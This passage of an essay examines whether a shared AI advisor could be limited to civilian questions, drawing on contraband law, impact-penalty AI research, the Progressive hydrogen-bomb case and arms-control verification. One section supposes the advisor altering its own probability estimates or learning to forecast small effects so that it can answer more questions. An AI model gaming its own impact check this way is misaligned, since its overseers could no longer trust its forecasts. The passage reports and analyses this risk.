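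Robert Powell objected to treating k, a state's sensitivity to a rival's larger gains, as a fixed preference. In his model, states want only to do well for themselves, but a rival's larger gain matters if the rival can use it to attack later. States refuse deals that would benefit both sides when the expected losses from war are low enough to make attacking tempting, but can accept the same deals when those losses are too high. His argument implies that whether a civilian answer is dangerous depends partly on current weapons technology, which the answer may not mention.

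Trade patterns offer some evidence that governments consider how economic gains affect military power. In *Power Politics and International Trade*, Gowa and Mansfield (1993) argue that trade makes both partners richer and frees resources that each can use for its armed forces. They expected allies to trade more with each other because governments welcome a stronger army in an ally but not in an adversary. They examined trade between pairs of major powers over 80 years from 1905, allowing for the size of the economies and the distance between them. Allies did trade more, and the effect was large and statistically significant. It was stronger when the world was divided into two blocs, perhaps because allies were then less likely to change sides.

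Friendly governments might trade more and form alliances for the same underlying reasons, so the alliance need not cause the trade. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, notes that studies of whether alliances increase trade have produced inconsistent findings. He suggests that governments trade more with allies that have promised to fight for them than with allies that have promised something weaker.

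If Gowa and Mansfield are right, close allies could share an advisor with little need for a civilian-only rule, since each would benefit from the others' strength. Rivals would need the rule much more, but they would also have the most reason to doubt that it was enough.

### Why a rich country may stay weak

The political scientist David Baldwin has argued that power is much less fungible than money. Anyone with dollars can buy almost anything for sale, but a state that is powerful in one domain may be helpless in another. A large nuclear arsenal doesn't make a country a trusted mediator, and a country with large oil reserves may be unable to defend them. On this view, it makes little sense to say that an answer from the advisor increases a state's power without saying over whom and to do what.

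Wealth is the hardest case for Baldwin because governments can spend it on so many things, but even wealth doesn't convert into power at a fixed rate. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), Liu and Yang found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, also rejects measuring power by total output. He subtracts a state's liabilities from its assets, since a government must feed and police its people before it can use resources abroad. As a rough proxy for this net figure, he multiplies a country's output by its output per person. If two countries each produce $1 trillion, but one has 100 million people and the other has 20 million, the less populous country scores five times as high.

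Beckley's rough measure of power, which multiplies a country's output by its output per person, is reassuring about large, poor countries but makes the growth example more worrying. If both populations stay the same size, the faster-growing country ends up with 3.1 times its rival's output and 3.1 times its output per person, so by this measure it is nearly ten times as powerful. Good advice about farming and industry would mostly raise output per person, which a large population cannot supply by itself.

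A better reason for calm is that turning economic gains into military power takes time, and other countries can watch it happen. The United States spent less than 2 per cent of its national income on defence in 1940 and more than a third in 1944. Even with its immense latent power, it needed years to build shipyards, train crews and launch fleets. A rival that sees tank factories going up can build its own, find allies or protest. The warning is less useful if the rival's economy is already only a third the size of the other country's, or if an advisor has also shortened the time needed to build a factory.

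Some governments choose not to turn their wealth into military power. Japan kept its military spending at around 1 per cent of national income for decades while it had the world's second-largest economy. But it had an American guarantee of its security, and it has since decided to spend much more. A lead in wealth may last for decades, and a government that has one can change its intentions within a few years. Poorer states can also compensate by spending a larger share of their income on their militaries, as the Soviet Union did throughout the Cold War, causing its people great hardship.

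Nuclear weapons limit the military advantage that even a threefold budget can give. If the slower country is sure it can retaliate after any attack, its rival's extra tanks and aircraft don't make conquest safe. North Korea's economy is a small fraction of South Korea's, yet few generals would want to invade it. In Powell's terms, nuclear weapons raise the cost of war and so reduce the worry about relative gains. A member without nuclear weapons has less of this protection, and even a member with them can face a richer rival that uses trade to get its way. The richer rival could also buy missile defences or the means to hunt the submarines that carry the weapons.

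### Three lists for a war at sea

Navies have long had to decide which civilian goods make an enemy stronger. Under the law of *contraband*, a country at war could seize certain goods that neutral ships were carrying to its enemy. Ten naval powers signed the *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909), usually called the Declaration of London, which sorted goods into three lists.

| List | Examples | When a navy could seize it |
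|---|---|---|
| Absolute contraband | Guns, armour plate, warships | If it was going to enemy territory or forces |
| Conditional contraband | Food, fuel, clothing, railway equipment, telescopes | If it was going to the enemy's armed forces or government |
| Free list | Raw cotton, rubber, metal ores, fertiliser, soap, feathers | Never as contraband |

The lists were a content test, and the Declaration added a user test for conditional contraband. It presumed a military destination if the goods were addressed to the enemy's authorities, to a contractor known to supply them, or to a fortified place or military base. Otherwise it presumed an innocent destination. The owner or the captor could offer evidence against either presumption. Conditional contraband was also safe from capture if the ship was due to unload it at a neutral port.

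The Spectator (1909) called it "an infinite boon for shippers to know exactly what is contraband" and noted that the protected goods included nearly all the raw materials of the great British industries. Food was more controversial, since Britain imported so much of it. In *Notes by the Earl of Desart respecting the Declaration of London* (1910), Desart, who had led the British delegation, put first among the disputed points the value of a rule that food could never be absolute contraband.

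No state ratified the Declaration, as Fandom's *London Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* notes, but when war came in 1914 the United States pressed both sides to follow it. According to *Nelson's history of the war*, Britain and France adopted its rules with changes that included rejecting its lists of contraband and free goods. They also began to seize conditional contraband on its way to neutral ports if, for example, the ship's papers did not name the recipient. Without such seizures, Germany could have imported its food through the neutral port of Rotterdam.

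The free list then shrank. Britain declared rubber contraband in September 1914 because armies needed tyres. It didn't declare raw cotton contraband until August 1915, although chemists had been making explosives from cotton since the 1840s and factories were already turning it into propellant for shells. Britain had hesitated partly because it didn't want to anger American farmers, who sold a great deal of cotton.

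Other goods moved from the conditional to the absolute list. In 1909 field glasses were conditional contraband, as were explosives not specially prepared for war. In May 1915 a belligerent's revised list made field glasses and explosives "of all kinds" absolute contraband (London Gazette, 1915). Britain merged its two lists in April 1916 because it saw no practical value in keeping them apart. *Prize law during the world war* describes Britain as having gone furthest in abandoning the distinction, though even its prize courts, which ruled on captured ships and cargoes, did not always ignore it.

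The user test failed for food in January 1915, when the German government took control of the country's grain and Britain argued that it could now treat any food shipment as going to the German state. The argument had some merit, because a government that rations all the bread can feed its soldiers first and leave the shortage to everyone else. In March Britain went further and set out to stop all goods from reaching Germany.

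The 1909 treaty never took effect, so it is weak evidence about how well a binding one would last. The members of a shared advisor would also normally be at peace, when a rival's harvest matters less than it does in a siege. But the treaty's drafters attempted much the same task as the drafters of a civilian-only rule, and their classification did not survive a war in which whole economies took part. A list of subjects that always counted as civilian would probably hold in quiet years and be challenged in a crisis, when a member would most want to rely on it.

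### Wheat for a country under blockade

The military value of answering the wheat question is easy to work out. Suppose a country eats 10 million tonnes of wheat a year, grows 8 million and imports the rest. If the advisor's answer raises yields by a quarter, the country can grow all 10 million tonnes itself, and an enemy navy can no longer cut off a fifth of its supply. Or the country could keep growing 8 million tonnes with fewer workers, continue importing the rest, and move the freed workers into its armed forces.

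If the members published the answer, every country could raise its yields, but some would gain more security than others. The importer would no longer depend on foreign supplies. Its main supplier would also get better harvests, but would lose a customer and the ability to threaten to stop selling. The same advice would therefore change how much power each country gets from its trading partners' dependence on it, which Hirschman called the influence effect.

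It would be absurd to refuse the question on these grounds. The harvest would feed people every year, whether or not a blockade ever came. The supplier would have several seasons to notice the change and look for other customers. Members that allowed the question would accept that some civilian answers make a country harder to defeat. They could still object to advice that makes it better at attacking, but a million spare farm workers could serve in an attacking army as well as a defending one.

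### What the neighbour would concede

Advice on a negotiation can transfer an advantage much faster. Suppose two countries are dividing 100 square kilometres of disputed land. Each would accept as little as 30 rather than let the talks fail, but neither knows the other's limit, and they are heading for an even split. One asks the advisor how much its neighbour would concede, learns that the limit is 70, and demands 69. The neighbour agrees and gets 19 square kilometres less than it would have from an even split, although nobody asked the advisor about military matters. If the land includes a harbour or a mountain pass, the winner also gains a military advantage.

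If the neighbour asks the same question, it learns that its opponent would also settle for 30, and neither has an advantage. Both may benefit, since talks often fail because each side expects the other to give more than it will. The members could therefore require the two governments to ask together, with the advisor as mediator. It might propose a border that both would accept without revealing either side's limit. This would deal with the advantage one negotiator gains over the other, but would also prevent a weak country from getting private advice before it faced a strong one.

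A fair settlement between two countries can still change the military balance for a third. In April 1941 the Soviet Union and Japan signed a neutrality pact. That autumn Stalin, who also had intelligence that Japan would not attack, moved divisions from the Far East to help defend Moscow against Germany. If two members settled their border with the advisor's help, each could move troops to another frontier, and the country across that frontier might call the advice military. If the members upheld that complaint, the advisor would have to refuse to help two countries make peace.

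## Judging a question by the consequences of its answer

Even answers about wheat and borders can strengthen an army, so the members might stop asking whether a question is civilian and ask only how much its answer would change the balance of military power. Under this consequence test, they might refuse the wheat question if the answer would free enough farm workers to join the army, but help a general who asked how to keep his soldiers' feet dry.

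Rivals might prefer to judge a question by the consequences of its answer, because they fear each other's strength more than they care how anyone labels the question. But the members would have to forecast the effects of each answer and agree on a baseline for comparison.

### The test as a formula

Let R(T) be the asker's military capability divided by its strongest rival's, T years after the question. The members refuse the question if

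E[R(T) | answer] − E[R(T) | no answer] > θ

E is the expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by how likely each is. θ (theta) is the largest gain the members will tolerate. We assume for now that the members have agreed on a unit of military capability, although no agreed unit exists.

Take the question about a battery with triple the energy density. The asker and its only serious rival start level, so R is 1, and the members set θ at 0.05, or 5 per cent. Converting all its drones and vehicles to the new battery would make a country 20 per cent stronger. The work takes ten years at a steady pace, so each year adds 2 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the details:

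| Who gets the battery | Gain after 2 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the asker, ever | 4%: allow | 20%: refuse | 20%: refuse |
| Only the asker now, but a laboratory publishes the same design in year 5 regardless | 4%: allow | 9%: refuse | 0%: allow |
| The asker and its rival, now | 0%: allow | 0%: allow | 0%: allow |
| Both now, but the rival converts at half the speed | 2%: allow | 9%: refuse | 4%: allow |

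In the second row, the asker has finished converting by year 10 and its rival is halfway through, so R is 1.20 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.09. By year 15 both have finished, as they would have without the advisor.

A member that wanted the battery could argue for a two-year horizon in any of these cases. In the second and fourth rows it could also argue for fifteen years, while its rival argued for ten. The members could settle the dispute by checking every year up to some limit and refusing if the gain ever exceeded θ. With a fifteen-year limit, they would refuse the battery in every row except the third, even where the lead was temporary.

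They would also have to guess whether a laboratory would publish. If the probability is p, the expected gain after fifteen years is (1 − p) × 20 per cent, which equals the threshold when p is 75 per cent. Honest experts could easily differ enough that one puts the probability at 70 per cent and refuses the question while another puts it at 80 per cent and allows it.

Both armies end up with better drones in the third row, even though it looks like the best arrangement. The formula can't detect an arms race in which everyone keeps pace. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes a related danger for a country that is already well ahead. The country's discoveries may leak faster as its lead grows, so more research could push both sides towards more destructive weapons without widening the lead. Members who worried about this would also need to limit how much an answer strengthens anyone.

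### What a refusal gives away

Bostrom defines an *information hazard* as a risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguishes several forms the information can take. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as a weapon's blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all a skilled developer needs. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which of many known ideas is worth pursuing.

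A refusal may reveal an idea even when it withholds the data. If the members told a government that, for military reasons, they could not share the battery design, the government would learn that such a battery was possible and worth a great deal of money. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

The advisor could give the same reply whenever it didn't answer, whether it had found something dangerous or nothing. This would hide the reason fairly well if the advisor often failed to find an answer. But a member that didn't know why it got no answer would find it hard to appeal.

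### Comparing two worlds

AI researchers have worked on a similar comparison for a different purpose. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to stop a powerful AI from transforming the world in pursuit of a modest goal. They proposed that it maximise

U = u − μR

where u measures success at its task, μ is a weight, and R (not the ratio used above) is a penalty for impact. To estimate R, the AI compares the future it expects with the future it would expect if nobody had ever switched it on. One version describes the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that seized power would disturb many of them.

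The consequence test applies the same method to a single fact, the military balance. An AI with a strict limit on its impact might do nothing useful. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's solutions is to exempt the AI's message from the limit, but they say this doesn't make the message safe. The exemption therefore doesn't help with a shared advisor, where the risk comes entirely from its messages.

Another of their solutions would carry over better. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand to an investor who would otherwise have picked at random. The investor had one chance in a thousand of picking the best stock anyway, so a world in which the AI picks it looks like one in which the investor got lucky. The members could likewise allow any answer that a human laboratory had a reasonable chance of finding. This might allow an alloy from a list of a thousand candidates, but it would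 rule out a battery that no laboratory was close to inventing, even though that is the kind of answer people would build the advisor to get.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review the difficulties with such proposals. One is the choice of the world to compare with, and each of the three they consider would cause trouble for the members:

- **The world as it was at the start.** An AI judged against this has a reason to undo changes that other people make. For the members, any shift in the balance of power would count, including one that had nothing to do with the advisor.
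- **The world in which the AI never acted.** An AI judged against this has a reason to reverse its own past effects, even after people have come to rely on them. After ten years of answers, the members would also struggle to say what that world looked like.
- **The world in which the AI does nothing from now on.** Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car on a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. If a member ran its power grid on the advisor's instructions and asked how to repair a fault, the alternative would be a blackout. The answer would seem to make its army much stronger.

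The formula uses the last of these, which is probably the most sensible for a single question. The members could make an exception for answers that only keep something working, but they would have to decide whether it covers maintaining a fighter jet's engine.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Any answer will have large effects that nobody can predict. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter then swings a close election. They don't think this should count as a high impact, since many other small things could have had the same effect. Naiff and Goel likewise want to count only effects that the AI can predict to some extent.

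A good reply to the breakfast example is that if an effect is as likely to help the asker as to hurt it, the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value. The battery's effects are harder to dismiss because they depend on things people can partly predict, such as which government will hold office in ten years and how much it will spend on drones. Forecasters could estimate these, but their estimates would differ.

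A short horizon would leave them less to disagree about, but Naiff and Goel warn that it misses delayed effects. In the battery example, an asker who will be 20 per cent stronger in ten years passes a two-year test. Better forecasting could make the test harder to pass. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that an AI's limited foresight helps their scheme, because accidental effects that the AI can't predict don't count against it. A shared advisor that could predict more than anyone else would find more effects to count, so it might recommend refusing questions for reasons that no human could follow.

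### Harm that nobody intended

A car ministry that asked about batteries might object that it never meant to improve anyone's drones. Moral philosophers have a principle for such cases, the *doctrine of double effect*, which sometimes permits an act with a bad effect that the agent foresees but doesn't intend. RRM Academy's *The principle of double effect in ethics* lists five typical conditions. Two of the sample questions fare very differently under them:

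| Condition | A battery for electric cars | What the neighbour would concede |
|---|---|---|
| The act is good or neutral in itself | Met | Met |
| The agent intends only the good effect | Met, if the ministry is honest | Doubtful, since the asker wants land that the neighbour would otherwise keep |
| The good effect doesn't come about through the bad one | Met, because the cars don't need the drones | Not met, because the asker gains what the neighbour loses |
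| There is a serious enough reason to accept the bad effect | Arguable | Arguable |
| No less troubling way would do | Perhaps not met, if a cheap but heavy battery would suit cars | Not met, if the advisor could mediate |

The third condition captures a difference that a test based on subject matter would miss. Stronger drones are a side effect of the battery, whereas the negotiation advice works by making the neighbour lose. Under the fifth, reviewers could ask for a heavy battery, which would bring many of the civilian benefits with less military gain because weight matters much more to a drone than to a car.

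But a rival will care about the drones whether or not anyone intended them. The second condition also brings back the purpose test, which encourages lying, and the members must weigh consequences anyway to apply the fourth. Uniacke, in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, asks whether the doctrine is relevant to dual-use dilemmas at all, as several writers have assumed. The encyclopaedia entry *Double Effect and Dual Use* uses the doctrine to define dual use, but notes that this definition leaves out research that industry and the Pentagon fund together, because the partners intend both the civilian and the military results.

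Forge (2013), in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, argues that scientists can be responsible for harm they failed to anticipate, much as a railway guard is responsible for a door he forgot to check. He accepts that Newton could not have known every use of his theory of gravitation, but physicists in 1939 and 1940 could see where publishing everything about the uranium nucleus might lead. A ministry with a shared advisor could hardly plead ignorance, since it could ask the advisor what else its battery might be used for.

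### Bad for whom?

Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by the amount of mass moved, killing everyone would have a tiny impact by comparison. Somebody has to decide which changes matter, and a shared advisor's owners would disagree. For example, a small country that asks how to detect approaching aircraft may see the answer as a way to prevent war, while a larger neighbour may see it as the loss of a threat it has relied on for years.

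What counts as a hazard in Bostrom's categories also depends on whose point of view is taken. He defines an *enemy hazard* as the risk that information will make our enemy stronger, and he points out that if the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the information is a hazard only for the criminal.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a way to measure impact without agreeing on what is good. They take a large set of utility functions, each scoring possible worlds by a different standard, and look for the one whose score the AI would change most. The members could each supply a utility function and refuse any answer that would greatly change anyone's score. But large improvements would count too, so they would have to refuse a cure for malaria. If they counted only losses, each member would have a veto and a reason to exaggerate its fears, as the holds on Iraq's water tankers suggest.

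The members could instead restrict the test to outcomes they all dread, such as an accidental nuclear launch or an engineered pandemic. They would agree more often, but the rule would no longer stop anyone from gaining a military advantage.

An answer can also be dangerous without changing military capability. Bostrom discusses threats that work because nobody is sure how leaders will behave in a crisis, and suggests that the superpowers may have kept their plans vague partly for this reason. An answer that accurately predicted what a rival's president would do could weaken such a threat, even though neither side's weapons had changed.

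### The advisor as judge of its own answers

The members would naturally ask the advisor to forecast the effects of a new battery, and the advisor would then be deciding what it was allowed to say.

Armstrong and Levinstein's AI has the same job, because it calculates its own penalty. They worry about what would happen if it altered the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They consider the argument that an AI committed to having little impact would keep its future versions committed too, but write that it "does not feel fully reassuring". A shared advisor might go wrong less dramatically. If its developers trained it to be as helpful as possible, it might learn to forecast small effects, because it could then answer more questions.

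Members could ordinarily check a forecaster's record, but the consequence test compares a future in which the advisor answers with one in which it doesn't, and only one of them happens. They could score simpler predictions, such as how many batteries a factory will make in two years, though they would have to wait fifteen years to score a fifteen-year forecast. Good scores on the simpler predictions would be some reason to trust the rest.

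Medical researchers deal with the missing comparison by choosing at random which patients to treat. The members could similarly choose at random which borderline questions to allow, and later compare the results. But a handful of states would supply too few cases to learn much from, and no government would want chance to decide whether its question about a vaccine gets answered.

A better safeguard would have each member prepare its own forecast, with its own experts and AI systems, before seeing the advisor's. This might expose a crude error, but when the forecasts differed, the members would not know whether the advisor was biased or had noticed something they had missed.

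### The hydrogen bomb article

An American judge had to make this kind of forecast in 1979, when the government asked a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act combines a content test with a consequence test. It forbids people to disclose certain nuclear data if they have reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation".

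In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin did not think anyone could build the bomb from the article alone, because that would take a large industry and many able scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country move faster by avoiding dead ends. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year. He answered the objection that other countries would eventually get the bomb by saying that time itself can matter, as it did when Hitler's rockets came too late to change the war.

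The two sides disagreed about what would happen without the article. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written about the hydrogen bomb, said that the article's design concepts appeared nowhere in public literature. According to a statement reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work them out from public documents. Warren declined to appoint experts because he expected them only to add to the opinions on each side. He concluded that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the issues.

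The judge compared the possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously damage press freedom, but someone could correct the error later. If he wrongly let it publish, he might help to cause a nuclear war. In March, he therefore banned publication of the technical parts. Members who share an advisor could also withhold an answer when in doubt, since they can still release it later. That works less well for a question about a vaccine, because people can also die as a result of a refusal.

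The magazine asked Warren to reconsider, partly because two secret reports describing the bomb had sat for years on open shelves in the library of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In June, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin held that officials had declassified the reports by mistake, so they were not legally public. Warren could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them, which is the fact that matters for a forecast.

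The ban lasted about six months. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at another government laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources for the secret. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another letter revealing the secret reached a newspaper. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

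Some of these people wrote because of the lawsuit, so what they wrote doesn't show that the information would have come out anyway. The government created an attention hazard by trying to suppress the article. When the members of a shared advisor forecast what others are likely to discover, they would have to include the effect of their own refusal.

### When harmless answers add up

Warren found that public sources possibly contained two of the three key concepts, but that only Morland's article explained all three together. American secrecy rules cover such cases through *classification by compilation*. An executive order quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that needs protection and that no single item reveals. The Code of Federal Regulations'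 *Compilation* (2013) applies much the same rule under a later order.

*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter written for American classification specialists, argues against using this power on mere collections. If a whole picture is secret, officials should have classified at least one piece of it, since an adversary can collect the unclassified pieces. It also argues that each unclassified item does no damage, and that any number of zeros add up to zero. This second argument is weak because items can do more damage together than separately. A stranger who finds a door key can do little with it until he also finds the address.

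The chapter is more persuasive about the difficulty of drawing a line. In its hypothetical rule, the location of one missile silo is public but the locations of all 500 are secret, which leaves unclear whether a list of 23, or 499, would be secret. Judges have had trouble with real lists too. In the early 1980s, a reporter requested readiness ratings for the US Army's 168 major combat units. Under an army regulation, a single unit's rating was unclassified. One court ordered the ratings released, but an appeals court reversed the order after generals testified that the army had always treated the information as secret.

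The chapter does accept that a collection may need protection if an expert has selected or evaluated its contents. A shared advisor would select or evaluate information in almost every answer.

The effects of separate answers can also add up. If each of 20 answers makes the asker 1 per cent stronger, each passes a 5 per cent test, but together they make the asker about 22 per cent stronger (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22), slightly more than the battery would. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a benign case in which two AIs help to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate, calculating its impact as if the other were switched off. Neither coordinate would have any effect alone, but together they allow the laser to deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They offer a fix for this problem but say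 it doesn't rule out others.

Judging requests separately can also make the members too strict. Suppose the two level rivals each ask for the battery, and the members look fifteen years ahead. Granting the first country's request raises its R from 1 to 1.2 if the second country will be refused, and from 0.83 to 1 if the second will get the battery. Both gains exceed 5 per cent, so the members refuse the first request whatever they plan to do about the second, and they refuse the second by the same reasoning. If they considered the two requests together, they would see that granting both keeps the rivals level, and they could allow both.

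The members could therefore apply the test to everything a country has learned from the advisor, and compare that with what its rivals have learned. They would face the silo problem whenever a country neared its limit, since they might have to refuse a harmless question about wheat because of the nineteen questions before it. They would also need a complete record of who asked what and what the advisor answered. Under the reasoning behind the compilation rule, that record might be more sensitive than any single answer in it.

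## What checking the rule would reveal about the askers

A complete record of questions and answers would help the members enforce the rule, but it would also show them what every government wanted to know. Even a clearly written rule could therefore fail, because a state may refuse to let rivals read its questions and the rivals may not trust its word that none were military.

### Looking closely enough without seeing too much

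Arms control negotiators have long faced the same trade-off. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, explains it using two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. The lower it is, the more closely other states must look to catch a cheat. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wider use means an inspector learns more about things the treaty doesn't cover.

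A rival can count battleships from a distance because their guns and armour make them easy to distinguish from cargo ships. But inspectors may have to go inside a drone factory to tell whether it makes armed drones, and there they could also learn about the country's other drones and its companies' trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. They judged distinguishability by whether the civilian and military versions look alike, whether makers develop them in the same way, whether users deploy them in the same way, and how fast one can become the other. For integration they considered the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. According to Vaynman and Volpe's codebook, they then weighed these features case by case and scored each property high or low. Some technologies changed over time, so the 24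 technologies produced 29 episodes:

| Military and civilian uses | Range of use | Episodes | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Both |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | 3 of 6 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft | All 16, including 3 that victors imposed on defeated countries |
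| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 | 1 of 5 |

In the last group, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", states need intrusive inspections to catch cheats, but those inspections would reveal too much. The one agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Nuclear technology is also hard to sort into civilian and military uses, but it is isolated from most other military work. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry. They raised no concern about inspectors spying on the rest of their defences, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

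Space technology moved into the dead zone as it improved. In the 1960s American intelligence agencies were confident that they could recognise a bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections there. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In three failed rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

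### How far the scores can be trusted

Vaynman and Volpe found strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 episodes and evidence against it in none. But they scored both the technologies and the support themselves, and scoring only high or low hides differences of degree. The dead zone has only five episodes. One is motor vehicles, for which their table records no agreement and no sign that governments considered one, so there may have been no deal for the technology to prevent. They claim only that technology has an effect of its own alongside politics.

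They also left out anything that can't be a weapon or carry one, such as computer chips and high-performance computers. They would have put most of these technologies in the dead zone, but states had little reason to limit them anyway, so including them would have overstated the support for the theory. A shared advisor isn't a weapon either, so applying the scores to it goes beyond the evidence.

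With that caution, the advisor seems to belong in the dead zone. A ministry and a navy can type the same question about a ship reactor, so military use would be hard to recognise. Every government department would have a use for the advisor and could easily ask another question. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI in general to end up there too. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, by watching the effects of what states do. A civilian-only rule regulates the behaviour of asking, but the effects of asking would appear only after the advisor had answered.

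### Are civilian and military AI inseparable?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, calls civilian and military AI "completely inseparable" because the same models, training methods and hardware serve both. He argues that a state can't stop military AI without also stopping the civilian AI its economy depends on. He contrasts this with nuclear technology, where inspectors can check how far a country has enriched its uranium.

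Dasdan wrote this preliminary paper with AI assistance and invites criticism of it. His contrast with nuclear technology is weaker than he suggests, since Vaynman and Volpe class civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, and governments still agreed on inspections. He also describes civilian and military AI as identical technologies in "different deployment contexts", which is a good reason to doubt that a treaty could ban military models and allow civilian ones. But a civilian-only rule would apply to the use of a single model, and context might still distinguish a question about wheat from one about torpedoes.

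Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, gives a more qualified account. He works at OpenAI and writes about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. He rates how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian use at each stage:

- **Algorithms:** very low, since their details are secret and the same ones serve both uses.
- **Training data:** low, though the small datasets that adapt a model to a particular task reveal more than the vast ones that give it general knowledge.
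- **Computing power:** low to medium. The same chips can run climate models or plan a war, but large data centres are at least visible.
- **Software:** medium, because a company can watch for misuse on its own platform.
- **Hardware that the model controls:** high, since a missile launcher is hard to mistake for anything civilian.

Hickey also describes a conversion rate between civilian and military progress. If a 10 per cent improvement in civilian work makes models 2 per cent better at military work, the rate is 0.2. A rate near 1 would make the two very hard to separate. In 2024 he thought the rate was low because models weren't reliable enough for most military jobs. That judgement is already out of date, since American defence agencies and NATO now use commercial models.

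His argument partly supports a civilian-only rule, because a single operator can monitor a platform. But he expects civilian and military models to remain similar in science and engineering research, where much of a shared advisor's value would lie. An operator would find the alloy question hard to classify even if it knew who had sent it.

### Every question through one door

A shared advisor would be much easier to monitor than AI in general because every question would reach it through the same channel. Monitors of ordinary AI first have to find the computers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a draft scheme for checking how rival states use AI hardware. In a forum discussion of the paper, a critic objected that the scheme fails if governments can build data centres the monitors don't know about. The author agreed that the problem was important but treated it as out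 of scope.

The members would know where their advisor was. If its security held, they would have a complete log of questions, each with the name of the government that asked it, so they wouldn't have to search a country for hidden questions. Reviewers could compare a question with earlier ones and hold back the answer while they decided whether to release it.

The same channel makes disclosure worse. An inspector in a nuclear plant sees one plant, but a reviewer with the advisor's log could see what the farm, health, transport and foreign ministries were all worried about. An honest question would often need details that a rival would like to have:

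| What the asker might have to include | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|
| The provinces where disease is killing the wheat | Where food may run short |
| The sea areas where rescuers keep losing ships | Where the coastguard can't see |
| The temperature at which its turbine blades fail | How far behind its engine-makers are |
| The version of the software its hospitals run | What to attack before the repair |
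| The least land it would accept in a border deal | How hard to bargain |

A government could leave these details out, but it would get a less useful answer, and reviewers would find it harder to tell an icebreaker from a submarine. Some governments would probably stop asking about what worried them most. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop verification before technical limits do.

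Reading the answers would reveal even more. If a rival's reviewer checked an answer that gave the composition of a new alloy, the rival would learn the composition and the asker would lose its head start.

### Better monitoring can mean better spying

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitors may not solve this problem. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain size. Software that spots an undeclared run could also infer from the same records how fast a laboratory works or how reliable a country's computers are. A government must also consider what a rival's future AI might extract from data stored today.

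In his account, a government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see. This leaves the monitors less certain, and politicians who dislike the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access. Their demands make the first government fear spying even more. Better analysis may catch more cheating, but it also makes each disclosure riskier.

Daley begins with the negotiations in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify the ban and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government chose its number by judging how much doubt it could accept, rather than taking the number from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

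He proposes a requirement he calls *filterability*. Evidence that a state is complying must be separable from its secrets, and the state must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government, and that some information will always leak.

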